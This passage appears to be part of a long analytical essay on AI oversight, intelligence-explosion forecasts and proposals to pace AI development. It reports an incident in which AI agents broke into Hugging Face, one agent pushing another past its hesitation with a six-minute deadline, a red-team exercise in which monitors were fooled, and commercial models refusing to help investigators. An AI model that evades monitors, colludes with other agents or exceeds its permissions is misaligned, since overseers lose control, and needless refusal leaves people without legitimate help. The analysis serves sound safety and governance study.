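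OpenAI's staff took longer to find all the models. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything involving the same family of models, but on 29 July staff found another version still in use. OpenAI does not suggest that any agent had hidden it. A company that needs ten days to find all its own models would probably struggle more to find copies that were trying to avoid detection.

The attack was a poor test of how long agents can resist a shutdown, because people may have had less to do with ending it than the timeline suggests. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they could not establish why the runs had ended.

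METR also had one of its researchers work inside Anthropic and act as an AI model trying to escape detection. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that fooling such monitors would be very hard for the models of that time, which had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so METR's reassuring conclusions may already be out of date.

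### When consulting an overseer does not help

An intent-aligned system could spare its overseers much of this investigation by asking them before it did anything drastic, but the agents in July did not ask. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognised it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

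Clifton and colleagues recognised in 2022 that consulting overseers would not always prevent a catastrophic decision. In the dispute over the river, even an AI system that wants what its country's ministers want could make a disastrous commitment in at least six ways.

An AI system acting for a government might respond to another country's system without asking ministers first. The other system could set a ten-minute deadline when the ministers need eight hours to agree on anything. An earthquake might have cut off the capital, or a war might have killed the ministers. The government's system might also misclassify a binding message as routine scheduling and so not ask for approval.

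The system might also ask ministers for approval and get a bad answer. It could leave out a crucial fact, perhaps because it had misunderstood what they cared about, and they would then approve a plan they would otherwise have rejected. Even with all the facts, ministers can misjudge an opponent, and they might approve a threat because they were sure the other side would give in.

Finally, overseers might give the right answer too late to change anything. If they had given up the power to cancel the system's commitments so that they could bargain harder, they would be unable to prevent a disaster even if the system warned them it was coming.

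Faster responses from ministers would help with the ten-minute deadline, and extra time might lead them to reconsider a reckless threat. But speed makes no difference if the system never consults them, or if they have already given up the power to intervene. Requiring a human signature on every binding message would deal with most of these cases, since the system would have to wait even when it would not otherwise have asked for approval. Ministers could still sign something foolish, though, and in an emergency with a real deadline, waiting could be disastrous.

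### From recoverable incidents to irreversible ones

People repaired most of the damage in all these cases. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of 2010. Investors rescued Knight within days, though it soon merged with a competitor. Hugging Face rebuilt its servers and replaced its passwords. It could not get back the private code that agents had copied, but the company carried on. Overseers who act too late to prevent one loss can often still prevent a worse one, so a slow response to a recoverable incident may do very little harm.

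Studied incidents also exclude the worst possible outcomes, because someone must still be able to investigate afterward. If one AI incident in a hundred led to an irreversible loss of human control, investigators could report only on the other 99, and every report would describe how people regained control.

Agents seeking long-term power might have given overseers fewer signs to notice than the agents in July, which were trying to pass a test. They would have had good reason to avoid overloading a service that people were using or attacking a company with its own security team. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

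People might respond faster if they believed something irreversible was about to happen. In 1979, officers rejected the false missile warning within minutes, but they had trained for that emergency and knew which sensors to check. Nobody at OpenAI had practised for hundreds of agents secretly working together. Practice in recoverable incidents is one of the best ways to prepare, and both companies improved their alarms after July. But there may not be many more chances to practise. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says that, in their personal view, it might be the last.

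How long staff took to respond in past incidents is probably a better guide to worse incidents than how long they had to respond. Staff who do not pass on what they have seen, or who dismiss alerts because most are false, will be slow to respond however serious the incident is. The time available depends on what the agents are doing and what they can damage. OpenAI had about 45 days between the first activity its staff saw and the break-in, but that is no reason to expect as much warning of something irreversible.

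## How fast AI capability could outrun institutions

OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing in 2026, and legislatures usually need years to write rules for a new technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared partway through, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. If AI started to improve twice as fast, lawmakers who took another 39 months would face six and a half years of progress at the old rate, and at ten times the speed they would face more than 32 years of progress.

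If AI progress sped up, overseers would meet more new problems each year and have less experience with each generation of systems before the next one replaced it. Faster progress would not change how long a missile takes to land or how long a stolen password stays useful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

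Even this is too generous, because people's own thinking and meetings would not speed up. It would be more like living through the same technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a period that advice from AI would not have shortened.

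### A feedback loop in software

AI research is unusual because the systems it produces may be able to do further AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what could happen once AI systems do all the work of improving AI software, even if nobody adds computer chips.

Software quality here means roughly how much useful work the same chips can do. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The easiest ideas usually come first, so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI researchers also get through twice as much work in a month. Each doubling therefore takes

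2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress is steady. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes four months. Each doubling then takes about 0.891 times as long as the last, so the second takes 3.6 months, the third takes 3.2, and infinitely many would fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 37 months. Software cannot improve forever, so it would hit some limit before then. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last and progress gradually slows.

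| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years 2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 year 1 month |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 10 months |

Overseers would find it hard at first to tell which row applied. The second doubling takes 3.6 months if r is 1.2 and the process is speeding up, and 4.8 months if r is 0.8 and it is slowing down. The difference is only about five weeks, in a quantity that nobody can measure precisely.

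Nobody knows what r would be for fully automated research. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If all values in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58 per cent chance that r is above 1. They also expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster initially, so progress could be very fast for a year or two even if r is low. Overall, they guess there is a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

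### Whether scarce chips would stop it

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past research that the feedback from AI improving AI software could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They consider two bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They find possible workarounds for both, but these may still be slow.

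Much depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. One model, by Ryan Greenblatt, makes the pace of software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where research compute is the computing power available for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46. Doublings of software quality then get shorter only if r is above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, unless whoever estimated r had already allowed for the shortage of chips. That is well within Davidson and Houlden's range, but above its middle.

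A shortage of computing power would slow AI research much more if extra labour added nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this with data from four AI companies, using two statistical models. Labour and computing power were good substitutes in one model, but strong complements in the other, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models. Both results may be a poor guide to automated research, because the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

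### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument depends on how quickly total research effort could grow, and does not require AI to improve itself in a runaway loop.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In early 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, even if none became more capable.

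Suppose AI research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year until it equals that of all human researchers. One year later, total research effort would be 13 times as large. AI effort alone would grow about 50-fold in about 15 months, an increase that would take human effort a century at 4 per cent a year.

This arithmetic covers only thinking. Researchers running a drug trial still have to wait for patients' results, and a particle accelerator takes years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be much faster in mathematics and computer science than in fields like these. They also think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as electricity supply, so the trends could not last indefinitely.

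Uneven progress across fields is only partly reassuring, because the fields that make conflict more dangerous could advance first. A state can develop a new cyberweapon with few slow physical experiments, but to develop a better way to inspect foreign data centres, it has to negotiate access to them.

### What the 2026 evidence measured

For a long time, outsiders had to rely almost entirely on companies' own statements to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders better evidence about Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that its models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

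The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

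Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report that software can grade the tasks in these benchmarks automatically, and that progress may not have accelerated on messier work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

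METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers.

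In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80 per cent figure. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, separate from the chips that train the final model. By Greenblatt's formula, giving experiments three times as much computing power as the old trend would have provided would speed up software progress by a factor of 1.6, even without any help from AI. Tadepalli estimates that, after accounting for the extra research compute, AI's own share of the acceleration is below half.

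The dispute matters because AI labour can grow quickly as software improves, but to get more chips a company has to buy or build them, or take them from its customers. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's present pace is weaker evidence of how fast research could go with a fixed number of chips, which is the case Davidson and Houlden model.

On the other hand, a doubling of overall AI progress would imply a much larger increase in what researchers get done (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because they use it better. If only the second part speeds up, its pace has to more than double for overall progress to double.

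We can check this with MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates for early 2025. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings, and software improvements were equivalent to another ninefold increase, or 3.2 doublings, for a total of about 5.3 doublings a year. To reach 10.7 doublings a year with the same growth in training compute, software would have to contribute 8.5, or 2.7 times as many as before. If research compute stays on its old trend and matters as much as labour, research labour has to increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra raises her own estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls it very uncertain, but staff at Anthropic informally reported a similar figure, about twelvefold.

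Google DeepMind looked for a similar acceleration in its own work and found no significant one, according to Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to a summary by the technology outlet Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

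Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim self-improvement could run without people.

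The two statements may be compatible. AI could do a large share of the work while overall progress stays steady, if new ideas are getting harder to find or people have moved on to other tasks. Releasing four models quickly also does not show that each was much better than the last. The October finding is the stronger evidence about speed because Google measured a trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave his opinion of what had caused some recent gains. The finding does not rule out an acceleration that began afterwards.

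### Forecasts that moved within a week

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had been running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

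In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team and no AI. In August, even the member of the group who expected it soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. The group now also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

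They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how they interpret METR's result. In August, the most aggressive version of the same model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November.

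These forecasts add little independent evidence, because METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7 and the dates should move later again. A surprise this large also gives reason to doubt the model that failed to predict it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach strong conclusions.

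### How late outsiders learned of it

Most people would not have noticed the acceleration from the models they could use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one sudden jump and otherwise a steady rate of progress. The faster trend appears when METR includes models that Anthropic had not released.

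The company's own reports were not a reliable substitute. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low at the time, but not that the survey showed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR also found in this review that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

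Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. In early November, according to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. By then almost four months had passed since mid-July, even though the company had invited outside investigators to look. At double speed, four months would bring as much progress as eight months at the earlier pace.

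### Slow adoption as a source of time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will have decades to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. AI may speed up invention without doing much to speed up changes in how people work. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to rearrange their buildings and working practices.

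Caution slows adoption further. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The more dangerous the use, the more regulators will demand. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to keep control through fairly ordinary means, such as audits, limits on what a system may do, and backup systems for when it fails. They would rather make society resilient than try to stop powerful AI from spreading.

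The evidence from 2026 challenges this view less than it may appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor already doubted that benchmarks are a good measure of useful work, and METR shares their concern about messy tasks. A company could double how fast its models improve while most hospitals and ministries changed no faster than before.

Slow adoption would protect against gradual disempowerment, which happens only if companies and governments across the economy replace people with AI. But some harms require hardly any adoption. A flash war requires only two militaries to adopt automated weapons, and a coup might require only one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a single company's internal test. Automated AI research needs no outside customers, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI could progress a long way before anyone else changed how they worked.

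Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a system has to get into other people's computers, bank accounts or weapons before it can do much damage, and that people can protect these. In July the agents got through the defences of two technology companies, though the damage was mostly repairable. Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. A hospital that takes five years to approve a new security tool gains nothing from its caution if attackers start using AI immediately.

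Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) accepts that AI will be a normal technology until much stronger systems arrive, but that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. Both groups also thought that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI out of public view, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. So the slow-adoption argument gives good reason to expect time to respond to changes that need millions of people to take part, but much less reason when a few people with a data centre would be enough to cause the change.

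### Proposals to slow development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

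In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and testing by outsiders, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

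A fixed wait would matter more as progress became faster. Suppose r is 1.2, each doubling of software quality counts as a much stronger model, and the company waits three months after each one. Including the wait, the first doubling would take seven months instead of four, and the tenth would take four and a half months instead of about six weeks. All ten would take about 55 months instead of 25. However large r is, the wait would prevent software quality from doubling more than four times a year.

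Investigators could use 90 days well but might struggle with 60. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, not counting the time to negotiate redactions and publish the results. OpenAI began stopping its agents about 54 days after the first signs of trouble. Neither 60 nor 90 days is nearly long enough to pass a law, so the wait would be useful mainly if somebody already had the authority to act on the findings.

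The rule would also be hard to define. A company could release a series of slightly better models, none of them "much stronger" than the one before, and never have to wait. If it kept buying chips during each wait, the next model might improve by a larger step. Limits on research compute, which Tadepalli favours, would avoid the first problem, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can compare models. But the same chips can serve customers or run experiments, so inspectors would have to check how each company used them.

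David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic could certainly pay for evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small competitor. This is a good reason to apply the rules only to companies that train the most capable models, as Amodei suggests, though such rules could still protect today's leaders from anyone trying to catch up.

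Lifland and colleagues do not expect companies to be able to align a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. They think a short wait would not be enough, and want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the method for training such a researcher. A pause in the United States alone might give Chinese companies time to catch up, but continuing might also help them by producing a method they could steal.

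A wait that applied only to American companies would narrow their lead over foreign rivals. This could reduce the rivals' temptation to start a preventive war, but it could also make Congress less willing to pass the law. Companies could start waiting voluntarily while Congress deliberated, but in September their leaders said that none of them could slow down alone. A company that waited 90 days between models would be betting that its competitors would do the same.

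## Whether aligned AI assistants could help in time

A company that waited 90 days between models could use its existing AI systems in the meantime to test the next model, draft treaties, or work out how rival systems are likely to bargain. If people can trust this help and it comes early enough, they could respond much faster to many of the dangers of advanced AI, and much of today's research on those dangers might turn out to have been unnecessary.

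### The case for waiting

Suppose ten researchers spend a year studying how AI systems should handle threats. A few years later, a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system that is as good as the best of them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, the copies could repeat the researchers' work in about three hours if it divides neatly. They could also study real advanced systems, while the researchers had to guess what those systems would be like.

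MacAskill and Moorhouse describe another argument for waiting, in which alignment is the only problem that needs work now. A catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over, and no other problem would matter. If superintelligence were aligned, people could use it to solve their other problems.

DiGiovanni replies in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* that leading AI companies also plan to delegate much of alignment research to AI, so anyone who discounts research on conflict because it could be delegated to AI should discount alignment research too. This is fair, although someone still has to align the first assistants before anyone can safely delegate to them.

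The right discount depends on how likely the help is. A common assumption is that research has logarithmic returns, so that an extra hour is worth less in proportion to the total amount of work done. If assistants later do 100 times as much work on a topic as people have done, an hour of human work now keeps only about 1 per cent of its value. If the probability that they do this in time is p, the hour keeps

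(1 − p) + p/101

of its value. That is about 50 per cent if p is 0.5, and 11 per cent if p is 0.9. A topic with an even chance of getting this help is therefore still worth choosing over one that will get none, provided that it is more than twice as valuable to begin with. To justify a p above 0.9, one would have to rule out quite a few possibilities. For example, the company with the best assistants might not use them on the topic, or AI might get good at engineering long before it gets good at philosophy.

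The formula also assumes that total research is the sum of human and AI research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a model in which human experts become research managers who direct AI systems. If people contribute 10 units of research and AI contributes 1,000, increasing the human contribution by 10 per cent raises the total by about 0.1 per cent. But if output depends on how well people direct the AI, a 10 per cent improvement in that skill could raise output by 10 per cent. People acquire the skill partly by doing the research themselves. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that even a research agenda that is far from finished could give later AI systems a direction to pursue.

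According to *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, saving all safety work for the final years before AGI is strictly worse than working both now and later. This is true if researchers have no better use for their time now, but people who favor waiting assume that they have one.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work should wait, including most work on nanotechnology, but reject waiting as a general rule. A problem may arise before AI can help with it. Even if it arises later, the best chance to solve it may come early, because people are already setting precedents, a solution takes years to put in place, or the parties will agree only while nobody knows who will gain.

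Precedents can last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027. People can also lose influence they have now. Machine learning researchers could threaten not to work for companies that cross certain red lines, but this threat will lose most of its force once AI can do their jobs.

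Searching for new drugs by hand is one of their examples of work that can wait, unlike negotiating an agreement between the United States and China to share power after superintelligence.

| Test | Searching for drugs by hand | A US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the problem arise before AI can help? | Partly, since people are ill now | Probably, since the race has already begun |
| Does the chance to solve it end early? | No, researchers can find a molecule later | Yes, once one country has won |
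| Are people setting precedents now? | Hardly | To some extent |
| Would a solution take years even with AI? | Not the search, though trials might | Yes, because governments negotiate slowly |
| Is agreement easier before anyone knows who will gain? | No agreement is necessary | Yes |

The last test is the most important for the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. A simple way to represent this is to value a share at its square root. A country with probability p of winning the race will then accept any guaranteed share above p².

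| US chance of winning | Smallest share the US would accept | Largest share China could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 51% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The chance to agree shrinks gradually as one country pulls ahead. It can also disappear early if both countries are too confident. If each country thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 64 per cent, and no split can satisfy both.

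However, a country that had won could break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, and suggest that AI could help. But AI capable of enforcing the agreement might arrive only when one country was already far ahead and no longer wanted the agreement. To address this, governments could negotiate the terms early and leave some verification methods for later, when AI might improve them.

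Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that people have time to consult better AI about how to share those systems. It is harder for a government to postpone other problems, such as a rival's attack.

### Commitments and questions nobody asks

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that all research on conflict can wait for capable AI assistants. By the time they exist, developers might have settled their systems' designs, and the systems might have made binding commitments. Overseers might also not know what to ask. A minister who has never heard of incompatible commitments is unlikely to tell an assistant to look for them. The group therefore aims, among other things, to produce a manual for overseers on training AI systems to avoid failures of cooperation. The manual might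 include instructions to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether. The group accepts that questions later AI can probably answer should get lower priority, so its argument supports a fairly narrow programme of early work.

DiGiovanni also agrees that some of the work can wait, but he thinks critics put off too much of it. Commitment races are subtle and unlike most problems an AI system would meet in training, so early AGI might be no better at them than human specialists. People might also train a bad bargaining policy into the first systems before anyone noticed the mistake. Even if research now solved nothing, it could show how cautious developers should be about deploying intent-aligned AI.

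In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni explains why general intelligence might not be enough for AI systems to bargain successfully. More capable systems should find it easier to coordinate when they all prefer the same outcome. But in bargaining, each side may want a different outcome, and the best strategy depends on what the other side is like. Two very capable systems that have learned from different opponents may therefore bargain in incompatible ways. An AI system could also become powerful enough to enter a dangerous dispute before it is especially good at bargaining.

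He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he argues that nobody should be confident enough of this to leave the whole problem to them.

In 2025, DiGiovanni listed subjects an aligned AI should study before making irreversible decisions in unfamiliar areas, including what makes philosophical reasoning good, what makes a belief or decision rational, and what is fundamentally real. The AI might also have to consider possibilities it has not thought of, its limited computing power, what it can infer from its own existence, and what to do when it is unsure which standards to follow.

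Views on these subjects affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can clearly check which views are correct. An AI system could therefore do extremely well on every test with a known answer and still reason about these subjects in ways that people would reject. If it trained its successors, it might pass its views on to them. It might also bind itself to follow a wiser version of itself, but define "wiser" using its current theory of probability, and the commitment would still hold if it later rejected that theory.

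Not all of these subjects are urgent. DiGiovanni wants the first systems to start with sensible attitudes, which takes much less work than settling long-standing philosophical questions. Overseers could also tell their systems to avoid irreversible decisions that depend on these questions, though a deadline might make that instruction hard to follow.

### Whether people could trust an assistant

Redwood Research considers what would happen if people handed AI almost all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and choosing a strategy. The first such systems would have to be on people's side and have good judgement on questions where nobody could check their answers. Even imperfect systems, if they were good enough, could improve the next generation's alignment and judgement along with its other abilities, and that generation could do the same.

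If a developer needs six months to build much more capable systems, and keeping them trustworthy adds 50% more work, it will need nine months with the same computing resources. A rival that skips the extra work will catch up unless the developer starts with a three-month lead or can slow the rival down.

Redwood Research guesses that if AI systems start out not secretly working against people, they would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead. The estimate leaves out most of the difficulty of making sure that they start out that way. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is a reason for caution, as is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models are harder to oversee.

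People could delegate less to begin with, either by letting AI do technical research while they kept control of strategy, or by trusting it only with tasks whose results they could check. This would be safer but slower. In the river dispute, the assistant read the logs in two hours, but when people spent ten hours checking its work, the response came too late.

### How good assistants' judgement is

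AI should improve fastest at judgements that people can score. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in early 2025 that expert forecasters still outperformed the best language models, but they thought AI could overtake even the best forecasters. In theory, a system could train on history in chronological order and predict each year's events before training on them, which would give it far more practice than a person could get. They accept that this exact method might be difficult.

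An AI assistant that forecasts well could help a government notice a crisis early. But practice at forecasting works only for questions that eventually have clear answers. A president deciding whether to make a threat needs to know what would happen with the threat and without it, but will see only one of those outcomes.

David Demitri Africa argued that AI could help alignment researchers suggest formal versions of a problem, but could not yet replace human judgement about whether a version captured the right concern. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months, but warned that a sudden improvement in reasoning or checking could let AI automate that judgement too. In October 2026, METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic still needed human help to contribute much to the most important parts of training.

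The evidence on bargaining is discouraging so far. DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the methods he studies, and the models tested in *GT-HarmBench* missed the best joint outcome in about a quarter of their games of Chicken. Nobody seems to have shown that an AI adviser helps governments settle a serious dispute.

One promising idea, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is for two governments to each send an AI delegate to negotiate in private. The delegates could share secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest, which would help when an agreement depends on information that neither side can safely reveal. This would work only if both governments could confirm that the delegates had forgotten.

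Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes tools that would give everyone professional-quality political analysis and produce plans for possible futures on demand. A reader experienced in scenario planning objected that the main benefit of planning often comes from getting people together to think, and that few people may read the plan itself. An official who receives an excellent plan during a crisis may need hours to understand it. So officials should probably practise with these tools in advance, even if AI can write plans much faster than they can.

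### Whether people in power would use them

An assistant helps overseers only if they are able and willing to use it. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can partly fix this by changing procurement rules, arranging secure access and training staff. They would be wise to do so early, because these changes could take longer than a crisis.

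An AI assistant may refuse to help even when people have access to it. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack. The company had another model that it could run itself, but a ministry might not have one.

Leaders may also ignore good advice. Politicians often choose human advisers for their loyalty or shared ideology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some would follow only the AI advice they already found appealing. A leader who wants to seize power has even less reason to listen to an assistant's warnings against doing so. Developers could train assistants to refuse such a leader's requests, but only if they decide to do so before the leader controls them.

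### Which abilities arrive first

Lizka, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks earlier AI systems may already have changed how governments and companies work by the time advanced AI arrives. Discussions of advanced AI often assume a world much like today's, which Lizka thinks could be a big mistake. If AI improves forecasting and negotiation first, people will have more help with the later dangers, but if it improves hacking, weapons design or persuasion first, they may face those dangers with weaker institutions.

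The record so far is not reassuring. By July 2026, AI could break into a technology company, but there is still little sign that it can help rival governments make peace. Even if a helpful ability comes first, it may not address the danger. For example, a government that can accurately forecast a rival's attack may still not know how to make a credible peace offer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human power grab could come especially early, because AI needs less ability to help willing people who already have some power than to take over by itself. If those people succeeded, they would control the more capable assistants that came later, so nobody else could use those assistants to restore the old balance of power.

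People have some influence over whether helpful AI assistants arrive before the dangers. Researchers could collect data on successful negotiations, write well-defined questions for future systems, and build software that helps models work through those questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that bringing an assistant forward by even a few months might be enormously useful if AI is improving very fast. This helps only if it speeds up the assistant more than the danger, which is difficult when the same model can both assist and cause harm.

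Another plan is to stop AI development before superintelligence and use human-level AI to solve as many problems as possible. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that this still requires a pause at some stage. Without one, people would have to do all the work between the time AI makes them much more productive and the time it controls the future, and nobody knows how long that period will be.

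### If every side has assistants

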